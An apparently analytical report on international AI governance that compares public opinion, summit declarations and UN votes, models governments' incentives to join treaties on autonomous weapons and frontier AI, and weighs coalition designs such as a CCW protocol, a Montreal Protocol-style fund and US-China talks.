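The British were the most sceptical of the weapon, and their government is the only one of the four that opposes a treaty. The four publics gave almost identical answers on the moral principle. Gaps of a few tenths may mean little, since people in different countries can use such scales differently, but nothing here suggests that British voters pushed their government to oppose a treaty.

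Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI across the nine countries was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. People who thought AI was good for society were the most supportive, followed by those with hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy did not clearly predict views on military AI in general, but it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system.

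The scores also look inconsistent. People agreed strongly that machines should never decide on life and death, then gave a machine that does so a score near 4, the midpoint. One likely reason is that the question described a defensive system, which people may find more acceptable. Governments that argue for autonomous air defence probably rely on the same intuition.

India and Israel are not among the nine countries, but both were in an older poll of 18,795 people, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Indians favoured using the weapons in war by 50 to 37 per cent, and Israelis split evenly at 41 per cent each. Both governments oppose a treaty, as the public-opinion theory would predict. But Brazilians were the next most favourable, with 36 per cent in support and 46 per cent against, and Brazil is among the treaty's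 leading advocates. In Poland, whose government opposes a treaty, 62 per cent rejected the weapons. In the United States, 52 per cent rejected them and 24 per cent were in favour.

The campaign against the weapons took this 2018 poll as a sign that people expected their governments to act, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019). Nearly eight years after the poll, the American, British and Polish governments still oppose a treaty. Voters may not care enough about the subject to punish a government over it, but neither survey measured this.

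*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, describes an experiment on what changes people's views of autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied whether respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall. Americans and Brazilians thus responded similarly to information about risk, although their governments take opposing positions in the Geneva talks.

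Publics resemble their governments in one respect on AI rules in general. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented regulations that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The random variation lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

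People chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, and this preference was statistically significant in every country except China. A smaller majority overall preferred international rules to national ones, and they had the most support when the subject was warfare. The public preferred international rules in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, while Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules.

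The publics of the two countries that lead in AI are the least interested in international rules, as a theory of national advantage predicts. But people could also be repeating what they hear from their leaders. Publics and governments don't always agree, since the British and Indian publics want international rules while their governments oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs cared less than everyone else about putting safety first. Most ministers, officials and company executives belong to this group, which may be one reason why governments differ from the people they represent.

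## Do countries line up the same way at AI summits and in UN votes on civilian AI?

Countries line up differently at AI summits and in UN votes on civilian AI, and neither line-up matches the one on weapons. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the statement that closed the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, then signed a fairly similar one in New Delhi a year later. Neither country softened its position on autonomous weapons in between.

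### Who signed at the summits

| Summit text | Signatories | United States | China | United Kingdom | France | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in general** | | | | | | | |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
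| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| **Military AI (REAIM)** | | | | | | | |
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The totals for Paris and New Delhi include international organisations, and governments could add their names later. The May 2024 row refers to the ministers' statement, because only ten countries and the EU joined the separate leaders' declaration. The hosts did not invite Russia to Bletchley or The Hague, so its absence from those lists is not evidence of its views. Russia's signature in New Delhi is the least certain entry in the table.

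France signed all seven texts. India signed all four on AI in general and none of the three on military AI, although all were voluntary. India's large software industry has more at stake in the civilian texts, so it doesn't easily explain this split. India's rivalry with China and Pakistan fits the split better.

The United Kingdom made the same choice as the United States six times out of seven, and China did so four times. These counts slightly overstate cooperation, since a host always signs its own text.

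### Why governments refused

In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason for refusing to sign the summit statement, saying that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. These objections don't fully explain the refusal, because Britain signed the New Delhi statement, which was no stronger on either point. A wish to stay close to Washington is a likelier explanation, though British officials denied it at the time.

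China refused to sign the texts agreed at both Seoul summits in 2024, although it had signed the first text in each series. In July, between the two summits, the UN General Assembly adopted China's own resolution on access to AI with American support, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reported. The September text's call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons is unlikely to explain China's refusal, because Xi Jinping agreed to the same principle with President Biden in November. China had probably come to prefer the UN, where it has more supporters than at a summit hosted by an American ally, though it still signed the text in Paris the following February.

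The A Coruña text affirmed human oversight of military AI and called for risk assessments, testing and openness about how armed forces use AI in their decisions. According to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), fewer than half of the countries present signed it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed a prisoner's dilemma.

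That reasoning applies better to a treaty than to this text. Signing created no legal duty, so C, the earlier model's term for what a country gives up, was close to zero. Ukraine signed even though it was at war with Russia, which had not signed.

The American refusal makes more sense as an objection to what the principles might lead to. In November 2025 the Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, presented a UN resolution on military AI with 63 co-sponsors (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The American delegation warned that the resolution risked "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association. A government that believes this has a reason to refuse even harmless principles. But this objection does not explain why the previous administration, with the same companies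 to protect, signed in The Hague and Seoul.

### From catastrophic harm to economic growth

The names of the civilian summits show how their subject changed. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

At Bletchley, governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for example because it could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In Paris, most of the text concerned access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration, while safety appeared mainly in references to the earlier summits. In New Delhi, governments focused on spreading the technology, training workers and promoting economic growth, and any steps they endorsed were voluntary.

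Signatures rose from 28 countries to around 90 as the texts moved away from frontier risks. Later hosts also invited more governments, so the weaker texts may explain only part of the rise. At the military AI summits, by contrast, signatures fell from about 60 to 35 when the organisers tried to turn agreed principles into practical steps. Donald Trump's return to the presidency explains part of that fall, since the American refusal to sign probably made other countries hesitate.

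American behaviour in February 2026 shows that signing a summit declaration can mean little. At the start of the month the United States declined to sign in A Coruña, and on 12 February it voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI. The following week in New Delhi, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States then signed the declaration. These choices are consistent if it objects mainly to institutions and processes that could grow, since the New Delhi text created nothing with power over American companies.

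### From consensus to a divided vote at the UN

Countries agreed on the General Assembly's first resolution on civilian AI, which the United States led in March 2024. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, hoped the talks behind it would be a model for discussing military AI, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
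|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | No vote | – | – |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on access to AI | No vote | – | – |
| August 2025 | Creation of a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance | No vote | – | – |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance, in committee | 79 | 57 | 47 |

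The third decision, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created two bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual report assessing existing research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss policy. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), also limited the resolution to non-military AI.

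Denmark, speaking for the EU, called the agreement on the bodies a sign that the UN was still relevant, while Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of 134 developing countries) and China, stressed that developing countries must share in shaping AI governance. Iraq added that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and that nobody should mistake this for giving up its priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

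### Two votes against the panel

Six months later the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the United States argued that the panel and the dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate wanted the UN to keep to its core work and not to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. No other government came as close to openly stating the industrial motive.

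Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members recorded no vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic (2026). The United States voted no even though the panel's 40 experts include two Americans, the same number as from China.

Several governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons welcomed the panel. Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Israel and South Korea. Those three oppose a weapons treaty, as do the EU members Estonia and Poland. Israel had joined the United States in voting against the weapons resolution three months earlier, but did not join it in voting against the panel. The British delegate also raised no objection and asked the panel to publish its working procedures. Of the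 12 states that the position monitor lists as opponents of a weapons treaty, only one voted against the panel.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

Consensus broke down in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, over a draft that Russia introduced with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, gives the result as 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions. The Russian mission counted 42 abstentions. The press release is dated 25 November, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reported the vote while it was still 24 November in New York.

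Abstentions do not count towards the majority, so the draft passed with 58 per cent of the yes and no votes, although only 43 per cent of the governments taking part supported it. A year earlier, the same committee had approved a text on information technology for development by 174 votes to 2 (UN General Assembly, 2025).

According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), Russia's draft resolution reaffirms that the UN should coordinate the global discussion of AI and supports the scientific panel and the dialogue. It calls for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" (a state's control over its own data and digital systems) and help for countries with little technology of their own. Russia left military uses out of the draft.

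Few of the opponents criticised the idea of a UN role. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom regretted the lack of consensus. In the EconoTimes account, only the United States, of these opponents, objected to the substance, arguing that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

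That complaint may have been about open-source AI, meaning software that anyone can download, use and change. RAPSI reports that critics accused Russia of paying too much attention to it during the negotiations, and that Russia removed the most disputed passages. The best freely downloadable models are Chinese, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to models they don't release. UN encouragement for open-source models would therefore help China's industry more than America's, so the American objection fits the industrial theory better than the British or Irish ones do.

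Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, accused Western governments of hiding behind procedure because they did not want the text to give priority to helping poor countries or to express concern that a few companies and states control the technology. Procedural complaints can be a cover, as Iran's on autonomous weapons might have been. But most of these governments had accepted similar development language in 2025. On the same day as the AI vote, the committee approved a draft on trade and development with only three no votes and 47 abstentions. Western governments that dislike a development text can abstain, but they voted no on the AI text.

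### The line-ups side by side

EconoTimes lists the EU as a bloc among the opponents of the Russian draft, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway. If all 27 EU members voted together, as they normally do when they have a joint statement, these countries account for 36 of the 57 no votes. The table below compares some of these countries' positions with their views on weapons.

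| Country | Treaty on autonomous weapons | UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Russian draft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes | Against | Against |
| Estonia | Opposes | Welcomed it | Against, with the EU |
| Ireland | Asked for a draft protocol | Welcomed it | Against, with the EU |
| Norway | Wants a binding ban on some weapons | Welcomed it | Against |
| Mexico | Asked for a draft protocol | Welcomed it | For |
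| Russia | Opposes | No objection | For, as main sponsor |
| North Korea | Opposes | No objection | For, as co-sponsor |
| Paraguay | Abstained on future negotiations | Against | Against |

Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, four of the seven governments that asked for a draft weapons protocol in 2027, are on the opposing side here. Ireland delivered the EU's objections. None of the four is hostile to binding rules on civilian AI, and three are already bound by the EU's AI Act. Norway wants further rules. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Norway and Finland led a declaration in September 2026 in which 22 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier AI before release. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign.

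Estonia's case shows why a vote against the Russian draft is a poor measure of opposition to the UN. The Estonian and Salvadoran ambassadors co-chair the Global Dialogue, and in February El Salvador's representative spoke for both about strengthening the UN's ability to anchor cooperation on AI. An Estonian no vote in November was probably meant to protect the existing process from Russia.

Russia, Belarus and North Korea take the reverse position, opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons but wanting a larger UN role in civilian AI. These positions are compatible because a text that leaves out military AI cannot restrict their weapons. Russia also defends the consensus rule in Geneva, where it is outnumbered, but in the Second Committee it was content to win a divided vote. Chumakov denied that Russia had set out to break the consensus on AI. Governments on both sides seem to judge the UN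 partly by whether they expect to win there. The United States, for example, was happy to use the General Assembly in 2024, when it was writing the resolution.

The 12 opponents of a weapons treaty split over the Russian draft. Six opposed it (Australia, Estonia, Japan, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States), and three sponsored it. Reports of the vote do not mention India, Israel or South Korea. We therefore can't predict a country's position on the draft from its opposition to binding rules on weapons, but we could from its alliances.

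### Industry, development or bloc?

The strength of a country's AI industry explains little of this. Of the six countries that made notable AI models in 2025, only the United States voted against the panel. Canada, France and South Korea joined the EU's statement welcoming it, and China's delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue. Four of the six (the United States, Canada, France and the United Kingdom) opposed the Russian draft, but so did at least 32 countries that made no notable model.

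The theory fits better if it is narrowed to the claim that the leader in a technology resists limits and its rivals seek them. The United States leads in frontier AI and was the only large economy to oppose the panel. China is second and wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Mills describes China's Xiong'an Vision of October 2026, which offers developing countries more open-source cooperation and a voice in setting the rules, and its proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Reports of the November vote do not record how China voted. But the United States also led in March 2024, when it proposed the General Assembly's first AI resolution. Its position changed with its government while its industry stayed in the lead, as happened on autonomous weapons.

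Development needs explain more of the support for the Russian draft. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Before the vote, Cuba said developing countries needed a real role in creating the technology and setting its rules.

Development needs don't seem to fully explain the votes, though, because the Group of 77 was divided over the draft. At most 76 of the 79 yes votes came from the group, since Russia, Belarus and Mexico voted yes but are not members. At least 58 of its 134 members, or 43 per cent, abstained, voted no or did not take part. A country that wants a larger role may still doubt that the draft would provide one. Zambia, for example, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take part properly in the next global dialogue.

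Bloc membership best predicts which countries voted no. Of the 36 identifiable no votes, all but Paraguay's came from members of the EU or the OECD. Paraguay has no AI industry to defend, but its government is close to the Trump administration and it is one of the few countries that still recognise Taiwan rather than Beijing. Mexico, an OECD member, was the exception among the yes votes, though it asked the sponsors to respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

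Bloc membership cannot fully explain these votes, because the same allies left the United States almost alone in February and joined it in November. Both the sponsor and the content had changed. Spain and Costa Rica steered the negotiations that created the panel, while Russia wrote the November draft, which contained new language on digital sovereignty and what appeared to be an attempt to get ahead of other talks. Procedural complaints from Canada and Ireland suggest that the sponsor and its methods mattered more than the development aims, but these votes cannot separate the effect of the sponsor from that of the content because both changed at once. A similar text from a group of developing countries without Russia would be a better test. If the EU and its partners voted for it, the November split would look mainly like a reaction to Russia's sponsorship.

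## What coalitions for frontier AI safety do these patterns make possible?

Frontier AI differs from autonomous weapons in several ways that change which coalitions could work. The most important is that two countries develop most frontier AI, while many more governments can build a drone that picks its own targets. Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford counted for 2025, the United States produced 50 and China 30.

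Private companies own the leading models, so a government that limits frontier AI puts most of the cost on companies, whereas a defence ministry that accepts a weapons ban gives up its own weapons. Governments can also limit frontier AI by national law, and the prospect of national rules moved DuPont towards supporting the ozone treaty. However, officials who expect AI to decide economic and military competition may count the companies' losses as the country's own.

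A frontier model could also harm the country that built it. In the July 2026 break-in, the developer and the victim were both American. This puts frontier AI somewhere between missiles, which don't normally endanger their owners, and ozone-destroying chemicals, which endanger everybody.

Finally, the chips for frontier AI depend on companies in a few places. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. Autonomous drones can run on cheap parts from many sellers, so no supplier has similar power over them.

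### When a producer fears its own technology

In the earlier model, a state accepts a rule if r × H, the part of the feared harm that the rule removes, is larger than C, the value of what the state gives up. For frontier AI, the model needs another term, S, which is the harm to a country from its own developers that the rule would prevent. The state then accepts the rule if r × H + S is larger than C.

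Suppose the two producers from before again have H = 10 and C = 5, with r equal to 0.9 if the rival joins and 0.2 if it does not, but S, which reflects fear of one's own technology, is now 2. If the rival joins, A gets 9 + 2 − 5 = 6 by joining and 9 by staying out. If the rival stays out, A gets 2 + 2 − 5 = −1 by joining and 2 by staying out. Staying out is better by 3 in both cases, compared with 5 when S was zero. The gap is always C − S, so fear of one's own technology reduces the incentive to stay out but does not remove it until S exceeds C.

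A country does not need a treaty if it would gain more than it loses by limiting its own AI developers, even if no other country did the same. A treaty matters for countries that would lose by acting alone but gain if their rival also held back. The United States and China may both be in this position, though nobody can measure how much a country benefits from limiting its own developers, and officials' estimates of that benefit could jump after one bad accident.

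### Who can block each design, and whom it would bind

| Design | Who can block it | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus forum, such as the CCW | Any one member | States that ratify a text nobody vetoed |
| Conference under the CCW's Article 8 | Half the parties, or perhaps one state if the conference adopts a consensus rule | States that consent to the protocol |
| Separate treaty, as with landmines | Nobody outside it | States that ratify, probably few producers |
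| General Assembly process | A majority of voting members | Nobody, unless it leads to a treaty |
| Agreement among producers | The United States or China | Most frontier developers |
| Middle powers and chip suppliers | Any supplier that nobody can replace | Members, and outsiders that need their chips or customers |

Under consensus, opponents shape the text even when they do not stop it. Human Rights Watch reported that in September 2026, Russia, the United States and others got the expert group to remove references to the design and development of autonomous weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Similar cuts would be especially damaging to an agreement on frontier AI, because most proposals concern how companies build and test a model before anyone uses it. Even the weakened text did not produce a treaty mandate at the Review Conference in November,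 JURIST reported, and the expert group will go on drafting until 2028.

Under Article 8 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a majority of the parties, now 65 of 128, can call a negotiating conference without consensus. The article, printed in ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), also lets any party propose a new protocol at any time and opens the conference to every state, including those outside the CCW.

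The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate by September 2026 are five more than the route needs, so it would fail if six of them declined to back a formal proposal. Some might well decline. *Code and Conflict* (Minor, 2025) describes a group of mostly European and Asian states, among them France, Germany and Japan, that broadly accept the two-tier approach but are wary of leaving the expert group. These states have another reason to wait because they just agreed to two more years of drafting there. Stop Killer Robots, which recommended Article 8 as a fallback if the Review Conference failed, argues that the choice of forum matters less than starting.

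Article 8 also leaves unclear how the conference would make decisions. Under it, states may agree on a protocol "with the full participation of all States represented" and adopt it in the same manner as the original convention. Governments adopted that convention by consensus in 1980, so Russia or the United States could attend and argue that the consensus rule still applies. Supporters would reply that a new conference sets its own rules of procedure. The question is untested, and if the consensus rule did apply, it would bring back the veto that this route is meant to avoid.

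Once adopted, a protocol takes effect six months after 20 states consent to it, even if none of them makes weapons. Article 7 might still attract producers, because in a war where one side has not accepted a protocol, the parties that have accepted it are bound by it only towards each other, unless the outsider agrees to apply it too. Read literally, this would let Estonia join a protocol on the use of autonomous weapons and still use them against Russia if Russia stayed out, subject to the ordinary laws of war. The landmine treaty has no such exception, so those of Russia's neighbours that wanted mines again had to leave it.

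In the model, a reciprocal rule of this kind ties what a state gives up by joining to what it gains. A producer gives up little if it joins while its rival stays out, and it gains nothing from its rival's restraint if it stays out itself, so the prisoner's dilemma largely disappears. But this works only for rules on use. A company cannot train a model carefully with respect to one country and carelessly with respect to another, so a frontier AI agreement could not copy the clause. The CCW also covers only weapons, so a civilian AI treaty would need its own version of Article 8.

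**A separate treaty.** Supporters can also leave the existing forum, as they did for landmines. Minor points out that any government could call such talks and would then control the starting text. Opponents could stay away but could not stop the talks. The drawback is a low r. If every country except the United States and China joined a frontier AI treaty, it would cover roughly a sixth of frontier capability, assuming the number of notable models is a fair measure of it. With H = 10, each member would gain less than 2 from the others' restraint. That is still worthwhile for a country with no frontier developers, because its C is close to zero, but the treaty would do little to reduce the danger.

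A UN General Assembly process brings in the most governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva that summer with all 193 member states invited and the scientific panel's first report available. The Assembly could also open treaty talks by majority vote. The 79 to 57 vote on Russia's AI draft suggests that such a majority would be hard to assemble on civilian AI and might not include the governments most interested in testing frontier models. So far, poorer countries have mainly demanded access to the technology and a share in making decisions, which a safety treaty would also have to offer them.

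An agreement between the two main producers, the United States and China, would cover the most AI capability with the fewest signatories. Each would have a complete veto, and other countries would have to live with whatever risks the two governments found acceptable. Inspection may be easier than for autonomous drones because large training runs need data centres that satellites can see, somewhat as warships could be counted between the world wars. Inspection would become harder if developers learned to train dangerous models with much less computing power.

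**Middle powers and suppliers.** A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in principle slow frontier development in both leading countries. Japan and South Korea oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Taiwan is not a UN member, so the group would have to form outside the usual forums. All four rely heavily on American protection, which is probably the greatest obstacle.

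### How the ozone treaty brought the holdouts in

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best example of how to persuade producers and would-be producers to join together. Its negotiators combined a threshold with trade restrictions and added a fund three years later.

The Montreal Protocol, which took effect on 1 January 1989, first needed at least 11 ratifications by parties that accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals. A country that ratified early therefore ran little risk of restricting itself while its main competitors carried on. The CCW's threshold of 20 states offers no such protection, because it doesn't depend on what those states produce.

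A treaty's threshold for taking effect can be set too high. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries, and 30 years later it is still not in force because nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it. For frontier AI, if the ratifying countries had to account for more than about 68 per cent of the notable models, the treaty would need both the United States and China, and either could block it. A threshold between about 48 and 68 per cent would let the treaty take effect without China but not without the United States.

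The trade measures targeted countries that hoped to stay outside the treaty. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later rules stopped exports to non-members and imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members could avoid these restrictions by proving that they were meeting the treaty's limits. The measures also discouraged companies from moving factories to non-member countries.

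Many developing countries still had little reason to join, because they had barely used CFCs and wanted refrigerators. China and India planned to expand production, which could have cancelled out much of the cut elsewhere. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but neither government thought this was enough. In London in 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to substitutes. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors and recipients hold seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, so donors cannot run it alone.

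One tool might not have been enough, because a fund and trade measures can succeed together where either would fail alone. Suppose A and B have joined, and a third producer, D, is deciding. D already benefits from their restraint, so staying out saves it the whole of C, say 5. Its absence lowers r for A and B from 0.9 to 0.7, a loss of 2 each when H = 10. Together they would pay up to 4 to bring D in, but D wants more than 5. If trade measures cost D 2 as long as it stays outside, it will join for a little over 3, which A and B are willing to pay.

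Trade measures also become stronger as membership grows. If losing all foreign trade in a product would cost a producer 8, and staying out of the coalition saves it 5, it joins once members account for more than 62.5 per cent of that trade. If it also fears its own technology, with S = 2, staying out saves it only 3 and the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent. Reaching the threshold is hard because the first members bear the cost of restricting trade before the pressure works.

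Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, but scholars disagree about how much each part of the treaty contributed. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives the threat of trade restrictions much of the credit. The fund more likely explains why China and India joined. Cheaper substitutes also arrived in the same years, and there is no comparison case that would separate their effect from the treaty's.

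Copying the Montreal Protocol for AI raises two difficulties. First, the United States led the effort to restrict CFCs in 1987, and the countries threatening to close their markets included the largest producers, whereas the largest producer of frontier AI is the country most likely to hold out. Second, an AI fund would need something to pay for. The obvious candidates are computing power, access to tested models and help with setting up national testing bodies, all of which developing countries have asked for in some form.

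China is already offering benefits of this kind without requiring safety rules in return. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. These countries may turn down a safety coalition that imposes obligations if they can get similar benefits from China without them.

### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

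The two leading producers are now talking, mostly through officials who handle trade. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet answered.

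During Xi's state visit, China and the United States agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's name for all AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's report of the agreement did not use it.

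China's commerce ministry said the first session had taken place within the existing trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This arrangement lets trade negotiators exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, which amounts to a side payment, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also end the safety talks.

Shortly before the next meeting, Bessent described an agenda in which the governments would share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both measures have a very low C, because neither government has to slow a company down or open a laboratory to the other. A warning about a runaway system also helps both despite their rivalry. The 1986 nuclear accident conventions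 began with similarly light obligations.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced what sounded like a more ambitious agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he also put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That wording would let a general order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

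The agreement came in the same week that American and Russian opposition kept a treaty mandate out of the Geneva text. The United States accepted a principle with its main rival, apparently without legal force or inspection, but refused to negotiate a binding one with 127 other governments. This fits the earlier finding that the United States objects most to processes that could grow. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

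Chip restrictions could still upset the détente between the US and China. Days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who list the new curbs among the threats to the détente. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

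### Networks, promises and proposals

The main standing body for cooperation on frontier AI safety is a network of government institutes that test models. Nine countries, not including China, founded it with the EU in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Five of these nine countries (Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons, so opposition to binding rules on weapons is a poor predictor of which countries will cooperate on testing AI. The network has survived the change of government in Washington, although its members dropped the word "safety" from its name in late 2025, as the American and British institutes had already done. It can run joint tests and compare methods, but it cannot stop a release.

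American companies have also made voluntary commitments to their own government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord implies that American officials see some danger in their own country's technology, so S is above zero for the United States. But it gives Beijing little reason to respond, because a later president or any of the companies could drop the commitments and no foreign inspector can check them.

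Governments outside the two leading countries have begun to make their own proposals. In a speech in Davos in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to act together and named AI as one area for doing so. In September, Norway and Finland led a 22-country declaration calling for mandatory testing. This is the right demand, but the signatories are poorly placed to secure it because the countries that host many of the developers and testers did not sign.

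The most ambitious plan comes from the researchers Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues. Their paper *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty whose members would monitor and restrict dangerous AI work at home. Members would also use trade measures to make staying outside costly, so that the coalition could grow until it was strong enough to deter the superpowers. The logic is close to that of the ozone treaty. The plan's weakest point is the early phase, when a few members would have to restrict trade with countries they depend on for defence and technology.

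### Would a coalition without producers matter?

The obvious objection to most of these plans is that a coalition without the producers would have little effect. Twenty-two governments can promise to test frontier models, but their companies don't build them. A treaty among them might do harm if it let politicians claim that the problem was solved, or if it slowed careful developers while careless ones carried on elsewhere.

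Minor, writing about autonomous weapons, replies that a clear legal rule gives others a standard for judging the states that stay out. Stigma then restrains those states to some degree, even though the law does not bind them. Some evidence supports this. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016 although the United States had never joined the treaty against them. It blamed falling orders and a political climate that made sales hard to approve. Seven years later, the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine. Stigma seems to have hurt the business of making cluster bombs without stopping the United States from supplying them for a war it cared about.

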